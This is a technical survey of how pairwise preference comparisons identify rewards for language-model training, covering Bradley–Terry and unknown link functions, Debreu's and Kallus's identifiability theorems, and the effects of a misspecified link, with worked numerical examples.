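With an increasing link, τ1 wins more than half of its comparisons with τ0 exactly when r(τ1) > r(τ0). Win rates therefore reveal the complete order of the trajectories even when the link is unknown. A system that can choose any trajectory and obtain it with certainty needs only this order, because the best trajectory under r is also the best under every increasing function of r.

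*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* uses this fact to argue that the Bradley–Terry model is optional. Developers often use a reward model only to rank several responses from a language model and return the one with the highest reward. The learned reward then needs only order consistency, meaning that it ranks every pair the same way as the true reward. It doesn't have to predict win rates, so an ordinary classifier can replace the Bradley–Terry model. The proposed classifier scores each response separately by predicting whether it won its comparison, and the predicted log-odds of winning are used as the reward.

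The argument assumes that annotators pick the better response with a probability that rises from 1/2 towards 1 as the gap in reward grows, which amounts to an unknown link. A theorem shows that a model which agrees with the annotators also agrees with the true order, but its conditions are strict. To guarantee the right order on 91% of pairs, for example, the model must agree with about 99.95% of the labels, and the annotators must be right at least 99% of the time on nearly every pair. Where people split 70 to 30, no model can agree with more than 70% of the labels. Comparisons can still reveal the order in such cases, because the majority answer on each pair shows it if enough people answer.

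### Decisions that weigh differences

The order of the returns is no longer enough to choose a policy when actions have uncertain results. The choice then also depends on the sizes of the differences between returns, because a policy's value is its average return, and an increasing transformation of the returns can change which of two averages is larger.

A KL penalty has the same effect even when the environment involves no chance. The best penalised policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), so the sizes of the reward differences determine how far the policy moves from the reference policy. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 0.5. If their rewards are 0.5, 0 and −1, the best policy produces them with probabilities of 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. Rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 give the same order but probabilities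 of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.

The size of differences also matters when improvements on separate prompts compete. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins on two prompts out of three, although Model A is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that any algorithm given only the winner of each comparison will fail to find the most preferred model for some preference and some set of feasible models, however large the dataset.

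A model has limited capacity and must stay near its reference policy, so developers can't improve the answer to each prompt independently. If they could, the order of answers within each prompt would be enough, because they could choose the best answer to every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that the loss on 27% of them ended higher than it began, although the overall loss fell. Trade-offs between prompts would produce this result, but so could overfitting or wrong labels. The same problem arises when averaging over people. A change that slightly pleases two users and badly harms a third wins two votes out of three, even if it lowers the average.

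### Three outcomes and two links

Wang and colleagues built a small problem in which an unknown link makes the best action impossible to determine. An episode ends in one of three outcomes, s1, s2 or s3, and the people who compare episodes care only about the outcome. They prefer s1 to s2 with probability 0.7, s2 to s3 with probability 0.8, and s1 to s3 with probability 0.903.

The logistic link explains these numbers with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A bent linear link explains them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. It has slope 1 up to a difference of 0.3 and a gentler slope of 0.516 after that:

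σ(x) = 1/2 + x for 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.3, and σ(x) = 0.8 + 0.516(x − 0.3) for larger x, up to a maximum of 1.

For negative differences, set σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x). (The formula printed in the paper lacks this symmetry, but the example doesn't depend on the flaw.)

| Pair | Win rate | Difference under the logistic link | Difference under the bent link |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 over s2 | 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| s2 over s3 | 0.8 | 1.386 | 0.3 |
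| s1 over s3 | 0.903 | 2.234 | 0.5 |

In both columns the first two differences add up to the third, as they must.

Now the system has to choose between two actions. Action b leads to s2 for certain. Action a leads to s1 with probability 0.61 and to s3 with probability 0.39. (The paper prints these two weights the other way round, which would make b the better action under both rewards.) Since s2 has a reward of 0, action a is better if its average reward is positive:

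- Logistic link: 0.61 × 0.847 − 0.39 × 1.386 = −0.024, so b is better.
- Bent link: 0.61 × 0.2 − 0.39 × 0.3 = +0.005, so a is better.

The two explanations agree on the win rate of every pair, so further comparisons of these outcomes cannot decide between them.

Action a becomes the better one when the probability of s1 exceeds 0.621 under the logistic link and 0.600 under the bent link, so the two links disagree about which action is better only between those values. This range is narrow because the two links have similar shapes. If σ can be any increasing function, the three win rates imply only that the gap between s2 and s3 is larger than the gap between s1 and s2, since 80% is more than 70%. The break-even probability can then lie anywhere between 1/2 and 1.

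Suppose that action a leads to s1 with probability 0.9. If the upper gap is 0.1 and the lower gap is 1, action a is worth slightly less than s2. If the gaps are 0.9 and 1, it is worth 0.71 more than s2, which is over a third of the distance between s1 and s3. The data determine which action is better only when s1 has a probability of 1/2 or less, in which case b is better under every increasing link.

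### Why noise carries information

Wang and colleagues' other example has a known link but no noise. People always choose the outcome with the higher reward, so s1 always beats s2 and s3, and s2 always beats s3. Both sets of rewards in the KL example, (0.5, 0, −1) and (1, 0, −0.5), fit these answers. If action a leads to s1 or s3 with equal probability, it is worth −0.25 under the first set and +0.25 under the second, while s2 is worth 0 under both. These noiseless comparisons therefore cannot determine the best action.

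A judge's mistakes become rarer as the gap in reward between two options grows, so their frequency measures the gap. Thurstone's scale rests on the same principle. A judge who never errs reveals only the order of the options, and a judge who rarely errs reveals little more, because few datasets are large enough to measure very small error rates.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) also shows, for sequential tasks, that comparisons with logistic noise determine the reward more closely than noiseless comparisons. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the precise structure of the noise and on unlimited data. Noise can be used to measure gaps in reward only if a stable rule connects the two, and here that rule comes from the assumption that the same link applies to all pairs.

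### Chaining differences

If all pairs share one increasing link, equal win rates imply equal reward differences, whatever the link is. We can therefore compare two differences without calculating either one, and with enough outcomes, these comparisons can settle the choice between a and b.

Suppose we add three outcomes to the example, one between s1 and s2 and two between s2 and s3, and each of the six is preferred to the next one down 60% of the time. The five steps between neighboring outcomes are then equal. The gap between s1 and s2 is two steps and the gap between s2 and s3 is three, so under every increasing link, action a is worth 0.61 × 2 − 0.39 × 3 = 0.05 steps more than s2.

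These win rates also refute the logistic link, under which two steps of 60% would give a win rate of 69.2% and three steps 77.1%, instead of the observed 70% and 80%. If the logistic link were true, the outcomes between s1 and s3 would have produced different win rates, and a fine enough ladder of equal steps would have shown that b is better. The ladder also reveals the link, because it gives the win rate for a gap of one step, two steps and so on.

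The economist Gerard Debreu proved a general version in 1958, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*. Write p(w, x) for the probability that people choose w over x. The theorem has three conditions:

1. p(w, x) + p(x, w) = 1.
2. If p(w, x) ≤ p(y, z), then p(w, y) ≤ p(x, z).
3. If one outcome beats w with probability q1 and another beats w with probability q2, then for every probability between q1 and q2 some outcome beats w with exactly that probability.

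Under these conditions, there is a reward r such that p(w, x) ≤ p(y, z) exactly when r(w) − r(x) ≤ r(y) − r(z). This reward is unique up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number.

Condition 2 is a consistency requirement that data can violate. If r(w) − r(x) is at most r(y) − r(z), then rearranging gives that r(w) − r(y) is at most r(x) − r(z), so win rates that depend on reward differences must satisfy the condition. Condition 3 requires an item at every intermediate win rate, and both of Wang and colleagues' examples violate it. In the noisy example, s2 beats s3 80% of the time and s1 beats s3 90.3% of the time, but nothing beats s3 85% of the time. In the noiseless example, the only possible win rates are 0, 1/2 and 1.

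The theorem went against the prevailing view in economics at the time. According to *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016), that view was that choices show only how a person ranks the options, so they determine utility only up to an increasing transformation. Choice probabilities reveal more than a ranking because comparing two of them amounts to comparing two differences in utility.

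*Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013), a reissue of a later paper, derives the result from a fact about lines in a plane. Each pair of outcomes is a point in the plane, with one outcome on each axis. Pairs that share their first outcome form a vertical line, pairs that share their second outcome form a horizontal line, and pairs with the same win rate form a curve. A reward of the required kind exists when stretching the two axes can turn all these curves into parallel straight lines. The same fact covers choices between lotteries.

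### Kallus's condition for language models

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) applies this idea to training language models. The aim is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose divergence from the reference policy, such as KL divergence, stays below a fixed limit. Both the reward and the link are unknown.

With a fixed limit, the reward only needs to be learned up to one positive factor for all prompts and one constant for each prompt. Doubling every reward doubles the β at which the policy meets the limit, so r/β, which determines the policy, stays the same. With a penalty of fixed strength β, doubling every reward would change the best policy. A constant added to all rewards on one prompt cancels, as it does in DPO.

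The proof that comparisons can do this is short. Suppose that a reward r with link σ and another reward r̃ with link σ̃ imply the same win rates. For any two responses to the same prompt,

σ(r(y1) − r(y2)) = σ̃(r̃(y1) − r̃(y2)).

Inverting σ gives r(y1) − r(y2) = m(r̃(y1) − r̃(y2)), where m(x) = σ⁻¹(σ̃(x)) is an increasing function that converts differences under r̃ into differences under r. Now add a third response, and let u be the difference under r̃ between the first and second responses and v the difference between the second and third. Differences add up under both rewards, so

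m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation. If it holds for all u and v in an interval around zero, then m(2u) = 2m(u), m(u/3) = m(u)/3, and so on for every fraction. Because m is increasing, its values at the fractions determine its values between them, so m(x) = cx for some constant c. The two rewards then differ only in ways that do not affect the policy.

The three-outcome example has only one useful instance of the equation, m(0.2) + m(0.3) = m(0.5), or 0.847 + 1.386 = 2.234 after rounding. Countless curved functions satisfy it. With only two possible responses per prompt, there would be no useful instance, and the data would show only that m(−x) = −m(x).

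The theorem in Kallus therefore requires the equation to apply widely enough. For every candidate reward, every difference u within that reward's range and every small v that keeps u + v within the range, some prompt must have three responses with exactly these differences, and all three pairs must be able to occur in the data. Different prompts can supply different values of u and v because they share the link. Kallus assumes a finite set of responses, so supplying a continuum of differences would require infinitely many prompts. A real dataset can therefore only approximate the condition.

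Sharing one link across prompts also lets us compare differences between prompts. If each prompt had its own link, the same argument would give each prompt its own factor c. We could still compare differences within a prompt, but we could not tell from the data whether an improvement on one prompt justifies a loss on another, which is the problem Whitfill and Slocum describe.

The constant for each prompt stays unknown, as it does under a known link. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning preference strength, notes that if people compare poems with poems and code with code but never a poem with code, the data give no basis for scoring a poem against a program. Training a language model seldom requires such a score, because the prompt determines which one the model should write. Training does require comparing the gap between two poems with the gap between two programs,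 and a shared link makes that possible.

Kallus also assumes realizability, meaning that the model can represent the best policy. Without this assumption, the win rates still depend on a single reward difference through an unknown link, but the right reward may lie outside the class that the method searches. The three estimators that Kallus builds on the theorem, which don't require the link as input, could then converge to different policies.

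### Whether the scale measures importance

The theorems of Debreu and Kallus give conditions under which a single scale fits the win rates, but that scale may not measure how much the differences matter. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements that people would choose almost every time, correcting an obvious spelling error and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. If the win rates are equal, the differences in reward must be equal too, even though the second improvement matters far more. They direct this objection at the Bradley–Terry model, but it applies to every increasing link that all pairs share, known or unknown.

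Chaining comparisons through intermediate responses answers part of the objection. Two win rates near 100% may look equal only because the link is nearly flat there, and a chain could show that many more steps separate the good medical advice from the bad than separate the correctly spelled response from the misspelled one. But if people notice spelling errors as reliably as they notice dangerous advice, the chain will also make the two gaps look close in size.

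One alternative is to ask about importance directly. Whitfill and Slocum had five annotators state how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. The annotators reported that this took 6–10% longer than simply choosing. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices. Some of this advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model was trained on the quantity being predicted. The amounts were also hypothetical, and the method assumes that a dollar has the same value whichever response comes with it. Baccelli and Mongin trace the idea behind the method to a 1955 paper by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet, and consider a similar assumption substantial.

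Choices between lotteries also reveal which differences in reward are larger. If a person prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of x or y, then r(w) + r(z) > r(x) + r(y), so r(w) − r(x) > r(y) − r(z). Baccelli and Mongin point out that this fixes the scale only relative to a format in which people value a lottery at its average utility. Reinforcement learning uses the same format, because it evaluates a policy by its average return. In the three-outcome example, one could ask people to choose between s2 and the 61:39 lottery.

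However, people may not follow this averaging rule when they compare lotteries. When Suppes and two colleagues tried to measure utility differences with small bets in the 1950s, they first needed an event that people were equally willing to bet for or against. Coins and ordinary dice failed because subjects seemed to favour one side of the coin, and either odd or even numbers on the die. They finally used a die marked with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ, but their data were still inconclusive about whether people follow the averaging rule.

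Absolute judgments can help when the noise varies between responses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* models each response with a mean reward r and a spread s. Comparisons again determine these values only up to a common shift and scale, so the paper also uses how often a response exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. With normal noise, the probability of exceeding a threshold k is Φ((r − k)/s), so two thresholds give two equations for r and s. If a response exceeds a threshold of 0 in 84% of judgments and a threshold of 1 in half of them, both its mean and its spread are about 1.

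### Rewards that comparisons cannot separate

So far each outcome has had a single reward. In a sequential task, the return is a sum of rewards for individual steps, and different step rewards can produce the same comparisons. Skalse and colleagues worked out which ones do, dividing all possible rewards into groups whose members produce identical data. The data suffice for a given purpose if all rewards in a group lead to the same result, such as the same best policies.

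| Unlimited data from one environment | What remains open about the step rewards |
|---|---|
| Logistic comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Logistic comparisons of full trajectories | Rewards of unreachable steps, and shaping |
| Choices between lotteries over full trajectories | Rewards of unreachable steps, shaping, and scale |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least the same as for lotteries, and sometimes more |

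The first row has so little ambiguity because fragments can differ in length. People can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, and this determines the constant that comparisons of whole trajectories leave undetermined. The known steepness of the logistic link fixes the scale.

Shaping, in full potential shaping, moves reward from one time to another. Choose any function h of the situation, subject to the conditions below, and replace the reward for a step from s to s′ by

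r(s, a, s′) + λh(s′) − h(s),

where λ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. When these terms are summed along a trajectory, everything cancels except the contribution of the starting situation. If h has the same value in all starting situations and is zero wherever an episode ends, every full trajectory's return shifts by the same constant.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel. A second scheme gives it 10 points for picking up the parcel, nothing for delivering it, and −10 for dropping it or ending the episode still holding it. Without discounting, each full episode has the same return under both schemes, so comparing full episodes cannot show which scheme people have in mind. This ambiguity is harmless because the two schemes differ only by potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment.

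These results also show that, in sequential tasks, comparisons under an unknown link determine the return up to a constant and a positive factor, provided the trajectories are varied enough for chaining to work. According to Skalse and colleagues, this means the step rewards are determined up to shaping and scale. Comparisons of full trajectories then give the same information as choices between lotteries, and only the scale is lost relative to the known logistic link.

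Noiseless comparisons of fragments are an intermediate case. Skalse and colleagues prove that in some environments these comparisons determine the reward except for its scale and the rewards of impossible steps. In other environments, the comparisons leave open any increasing transformation of the step rewards that keeps zero at zero. The results can differ because a fragment's return is the sum of its step rewards. A fragment with one good step and one bad step has a positive return only if the good step outweighs the bad one, so comparing it with an empty fragment gives some information about the sizes of the rewards, even though the judge never errs.

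Every row of the table leaves rewards completely unconstrained for steps that cannot occur in the environment where people made their comparisons. This has no effect while the system stays in that environment. If it moves to one where those steps can occur, the rewards it assigns to them depend on how the learning method happens to generalise.

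## What goes wrong when the assumed link is false

Most systems that learn from comparisons use the logistic link whether or not people's answers follow it. Training does not reveal a mismatch, because minimising the logistic loss yields a reward for almost any set of answers. When the link is wrong, the learned reward depends on which pairs people compared, even with unlimited data.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

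Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out which reward the loss selects. Take one pair of responses. Let p be the true probability that people prefer the first, and let q = σ(x) be the probability that a candidate reward predicts from the difference x. Averaged over many answers, the logistic loss on this pair is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

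The first term, H(p), measures how unpredictable the answers are and is the same for every candidate reward. The second is the KL divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities,

KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero if q = p and positive otherwise. Over a whole dataset, the loss is therefore a constant plus the average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. Minimising the loss finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to people's true preference probabilities in this weighted sense. If some available reward matches all the probabilities, the fit recovers them. If none does, the weights determine where the errors go.

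Overconfident predictions add the most to the expected log loss. If the true probability is 90%, predicting 99% adds 4.7 times as much as predicting 81%, although both are off by nine percentage points. When each response has its own free reward parameter, the best fit predicts the right total number of wins for each response, but it can still be wrong about which opponents those wins came from.

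### Three responses and a lottery

Suppose the true rewards of three responses are A = 0.4, B = 0.1 and C = 0, and people answer according to the linear link with slope 1. Then A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. An analyst who knows the link gets the same rewards from any two of these win rates.

Suppose the analyst assumes the logistic link instead. If people compared only A with B and B with C, the fitted difference between A and C is ln(0.8/0.2) + ln(0.6/0.4) = 1.386 + 0.405 = 1.79. If they compared only A with C and B with C, that difference is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The fitted difference between B and C is 0.405 in both cases.

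A system then has to choose between producing B for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of A and otherwise C. Under the true rewards, B is worth 0.1 and the lottery is worth 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so B is better. With the first fit, the system still chooses B, because B's fitted reward is 0.405 and the lottery is worth 0.2 × 1.79 = 0.36. The second fit gives B the same reward but raises the lottery's value to 0.2 × 2.20 = 0.44, so the system wrongly chooses the lottery.

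The last column of the table gives (B − C)/(A − C), the chance of A at which the lottery becomes as good as B.

| Source of the rewards | A − C | B − C | Break-even chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.40 | 0.10 | 25.0% |
| Logistic fit to AB and BC | 1.79 | 0.41 | 22.6% |
| Logistic fit to AC and BC | 2.20 | 0.41 | 18.5% |
| Logistic fit to AB and AC | 2.20 | 0.81 | 36.9% |
| Logistic fit to all three, equally often | 2.00 | 0.49 | 24.4% |

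The larger numbers in the second column are mostly a harmless change of unit, but the changed ratio is harmful. Even the first fit gives the wrong answer if the chance of A is between 22.6% and 25%. The fit to AB and AC errs in the opposite direction, rejecting lotteries that are better than B. Kallus warns that a wrong link can misalign the policy as well as bias the reward. Under a fixed limit on KL divergence, the best policy for these three responses depends on the same ratio.

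With all three pairs in the data, the logistic model can no longer match every win rate. The best fit predicts that A beats B 81.9% of the time instead of 80%, B beats C 61.9% instead of 60%, and A beats C 88.1% instead of 90%. A's total still matches the data, at 170 wins if people compare each pair 100 times. The fit leads to the right choice here because people compare each pair equally often. If they compared A with B less than about a ninth as often as each of the other pairs, the fit would favour the lottery.

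### When the fit is exact

Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if and only if each response y to a prompt has a positive number h(y) such that, for every pair in the data,

(share of records in which y1 beat y0) / (share in which y0 beat y1) = h(y1)/h(y0).

The reward is then ln h(y), up to a constant for each prompt. In the example, the odds of A over B are 4 and the odds of B over C are 1.5. The odds of A over C should therefore be 6, but they are 9.

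The condition can fail only if the compared pairs form a loop. Each fit to two pairs matches its data perfectly, even though the fits disagree with each other and with the true rewards. A perfect fit to data without loops is therefore no evidence that the link is logistic. A dataset with two responses per prompt has no loops, so a misfit can appear only through the parameters that different prompts share.

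Pukdee and colleagues relate the condition to how the data were generated. Suppose that for each prompt, one process generates the winning response with probability p₊(y) and another independently generates the losing one with probability p₋(y). The ratio on the left is then p₊(y1)p₋(y0) divided by p₊(y0)p₋(y1), so the condition holds with h(y) = p₊(y)/p₋(y), and the reward is ln(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). Conversely, any preference probabilities that follow the Bradley–Terry model match those of some dataset with independent winners and losers.

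Some developers create preference pairs by having a strong model write every winner and a weak model write every loser. The logistic link then holds exactly, but the learned reward measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given response, so it reflects what people want only to the extent that this ratio does.

Pukdee and colleagues also suggest treating dependence between winners and losers as a warning sign, for example when someone produces the winner by editing the loser. But winners and losers can be dependent even when a Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences perfectly. Suppose a model writes A and B equally often, each pair consists of two independent samples, and A beats B 80% of the time. Counting pairs of identical responses, A is the winner in 65% of pairs and B is the loser in 65%. If winner and loser were independent, A would be the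 winner and B the loser in 42% of pairs, but the actual figure is 40%.

### Simulated and real reward models

Pukdee and colleagues ran a simulation with 16 items to check the prediction that more data leads to the closest Bradley–Terry model instead of the true preferences. They started from Bradley–Terry preferences and added cycles, making A somewhat more likely to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. They balanced these changes so that each item's total wins stayed the same, which leaves the closest Bradley–Terry model unchanged.

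As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned reward approached that model, with the root-mean-square error falling from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted win probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Without the cycles, it fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

They also trained a separate reward for language-model responses on each of four public datasets, using 10,000 pairs per dataset. Each reward was a linear function of the internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four rewards on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. The reward trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82.2% of the pairs correctly, and the one trained on SHP ranked 78.4% correctly. The rewards trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasize safety, ranked 74.0% and 74.8% correctly.

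Pukdee and colleagues attribute part of this gap to connectivity, a measure of how well the training pairs reveal the differences between candidate rewards that matter on the test pairs. Connectivity for SHP was about five times that for HH-RLHF and 18 times that for PKU-SafeRLHF. These results show that the choice of comparisons matters in practice, but they cannot isolate the effect of a false link, because the datasets cover different subjects and another reward model supplied the test labels. Accuracy also depends only on the order within each pair, so a reward that led to the wrong choice in the lottery example could still score 100%.

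### Strong preferences magnify errors

Where the logistic link is nearly flat, small errors in win rates become large errors in reward. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied how such errors spread to pairs that nobody compared. If p₁₂ is the probability that response 1 beats response 2, a model with link σ predicts

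p₁₃ = σ(σ⁻¹(p₁₂) + σ⁻¹(p₂₃)).

Suppose the data say that response 1 beats response 2 in 99% of comparisons and response 2 beats response 3 in 2%. Because of chance differences in training, one model learns 99.99% for the first pair and another learns 98.01%. Both are within one percentage point of the data. For the missing pair, however, the first model predicts that response 1 wins 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50.1%. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first figure, but its own formula gives 0.995.)

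Their theorem covers every smooth, strictly increasing, symmetric link that approaches 0 and 1 only at infinity. For any such link and any number M, there are win rates at which a small change in p₁₂ changes p₁₃ by more than M times as much. The factor is the link's slope at the reward difference between options 1 and 3, divided by its slope at the difference between options 1 and 2, so it is large when two strong preferences nearly cancel. The linear link has a constant slope within its cut-off, so the factor there is 1.

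Such magnification is uncommon if win rates are spread evenly. Under the formula Xu and Kankanhalli derive for the Bradley–Terry model, the factor exceeds 2 for 7.4% of possible combinations of p₁₂ and p₂₃, and exceeds 10 for 0.3%. It matters most for datasets with many one-sided comparisons, such as those between dangerous and safe answers.

A false link produces such errors systematically. Suppose 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, but the analyst uses the plain logistic link. A true reward difference of 5 then produces a win rate of 94.4%, and a difference of 10 produces 95.0%. The plain link converts these win rates into differences of 2.82 and 2.94. The win rates it predicts from the true differences are only about five percentage points too high, but the second difference it infers is barely larger than the first, when it should be twice as large.

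Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on synthetic preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. The first animal was preferred to the second in 99% of the comparisons between them. Xu and Kankanhalli varied the share preferring the second to the third from 0 to 100%, and included no comparisons of the first with the third. Relatively small changes in the data swung the trained models' preferences from near 0 to near 1. Some swings occurred outside the regions where the theory predicts them, which Xu and Kankanhalli suspect is due to biases in the language model or difficulties in optimisation.

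They recommend either weakening strong preferences or accepting the fragility where such preferences matter, for instance in a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour. They also recommend rankings of three or more responses, because their measure of sensitivity is lower for longer rankings. This comparison favours longer rankings less than it seems to, because each particular ranking of many responses has a small probability, so absolute changes in that probability tend to be small as well.

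### How far a wrong model of people distorts the reward

A broader literature covers the same problem for demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from their actions. It usually assumes Boltzmann rationality, which means the person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(γQ), where Q is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. With only two actions, this is the logistic link with steepness γ, applied to the difference in Q.

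People depart from this model in systematic ways, and ignoring these departures can lead to serious errors in the inferred reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared inference using the right model of the bias with inference that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

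The first theorem in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a nearly correct model of a person can still lead to large errors in the inferred reward. For any dataset of continuous actions, one can construct a person whose behaviour is as close as desired to the assumed model, in KL divergence, in every situation and under every reward. Each recorded action is the most likely one for this person, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

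The construction changes the person's probabilities only at the recorded actions, in spikes too narrow to affect the divergence much. Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice. The construction also does not carry over directly to comparisons, which have two possible answers instead of a continuum.

Their second theorem gives a condition under which the error stays small. If the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downward at a rate of at least c under both the true and the assumed model, then

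expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the two models.

For a single unknown reward difference under the logistic link, c is the smallest slope of the link over the range of possible differences. If the difference can reach 2, the factor 2/c is 19. If it can reach 10, the factor is about 44,000, and the guarantee is of little use unless the model is almost perfect.

The argument behind the bound also applies to A and B in the lottery example. Their true difference is 0.3, but the logistic link turns the 80% win rate into a difference of 1.386, so the squared error is 1.18. The KL divergence is 0.114 and the slope at 1.386 is 0.16, so the bound is 1.42. Most of this error is a harmless change of unit, but the measure still includes it.

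Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated the role of chance, undervalued later rewards, misjudged the engine power of a lunar lander or were still learning to fly it. They also collected landing attempts from ten real people, who tended to crash because they did not compensate properly for gravity. In all these tests, the reward error shrank as the assumed model approached the true one, and small modelling errors did not cause large reward errors. However, each task had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the position of the landing pad, so there was little room for error about the relative sizes of several rewards.

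### Which errors leave the decision intact

A wrong reward does no harm if it leads to the right policy. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) therefore ask which false assumptions still yield a reward with the correct best policies, and which yield one that ranks all policies correctly. They consider the case where data is unlimited and people take every action with positive probability.

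- **Best policies.** The Boltzmann model recovers them if and only if the person takes the best actions with the highest probability in every situation. The other probabilities can be anything above zero.
- **Order of all policies.** The Boltzmann model recovers it if and only if the person also follows a Boltzmann model, possibly with a different γ.

The first result is consistent with the lottery example, where people always favoured the better response but the fitted reward led to the wrong choice. A demonstrator choosing between B and the lottery weighs the chances personally, and the data show which option the person takes more often. In the example, people compared only the outcomes, so the system had to work out the lottery's value from the fitted differences. Even with demonstrations, the first guarantee is not enough for a system that cannot reach the best policy because of a KL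 penalty or limited capacity. Such a system has to choose among inferior policies, so it also needs to rank them correctly.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced this yes-or-no standard with a distance between rewards. They remove the parts of each reward that do not affect the order of policies, scale what remains to length one, and take half the distance between the results. The measure runs from 0, for rewards that order all policies the same way, to 1, for exactly opposite rewards. By this measure, a Boltzmann model keeps the error within ε exactly when the person's behavior, biases included, is what the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one.

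Most of their other results are negative. No model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward can guarantee an error below 1 after arbitrary small changes in behaviour. This is easiest to see when the rewards are tiny. Under the logistic link, a response that is better by 0.01 has a win rate of 50.25%, and lowering that rate by half a percentage point, to 49.75%, implies that the response is worse by 0.01.

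The parameters of these two rewards differ by only 0.02, so Hong and colleagues would treat the rewards as close, while Skalse and Abate treat them as opposites. Unsystematic errors in the data can cause this reversal, but a wrong link that is increasing and symmetric cannot, because it still assigns the better response more than half of the wins.

The Boltzmann model also fails if its assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong. Potential shaping, which moves reward between steps, is invisible only at the discount factor used to construct it. Shaping at 0.950 and evaluating at 0.951 leaves a remainder of −0.001·h(s′) at each step, which is −1 when h(s′) is 1,000. Skalse and Abate prove that such errors can push the distance between the two rewards to at least 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and that a wrong model of how actions change the situation can do the same. These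 results describe the worst case over all possible rewards, and ruling out rewards with very large shaping terms would weaken them.

Trying to avoid these problems by learning the model of people together with the reward fails in general, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 (recounted by Skalse and Abate, 2024, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). If a learner looks for the simplest joint explanation of a single stream of behaviour, some explanations that fit the data and are simple enough to be chosen include a badly wrong reward. Their result allows almost any relation between reward and behaviour, whereas an unknown link leaves far less freedom because one increasing function has to account for the answers on every pair.

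## How much data the assumption saves, and how to test it

The logistic link would be easier to defend if it greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed. Statisticians have studied the possible saving for a fixed list of n items, such as chess players or language models, that can be compared repeatedly. If the goal is only to rank the items, knowing the link saves very little unless some items win almost every time.

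### Ranking by counting wins

Suppose the better of two items wins 70% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, guarantees that the item with more wins after 38 comparisons is the better one with at least 95% probability. If the better item wins only 51% of the time, the same guarantee takes about 15,000 comparisons. Knowing the link changes neither number, because under every increasing link the better item is the one that wins more than half the time.

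With more items a link might help, since it ties the win rates of different pairs together. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, worked out how much. They give each item a score, the probability that it beats a randomly chosen other item. Under any increasing link, the scores and the rewards have the same order. To find, say, the top ten items, their algorithm repeats three steps:

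1. It compares every undecided item with a random opponent and updates the item's share of wins.
2. It puts a confidence interval around each share, which narrows as the comparisons accumulate.
3. Once an item is clearly inside or outside the top ten, the algorithm records the result and stops testing that item.

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is the sum of 1/gap² over all items. For an item in the top ten, the gap is its lead in score over the eleventh item. For any other item, it is the difference between its score and the tenth item's. This bound holds for any table of win rates, including tables that no reward could produce. Because the algorithm stops comparing clear cases early, it can need up to n times fewer comparisons than a method that chooses all pairs in advance.

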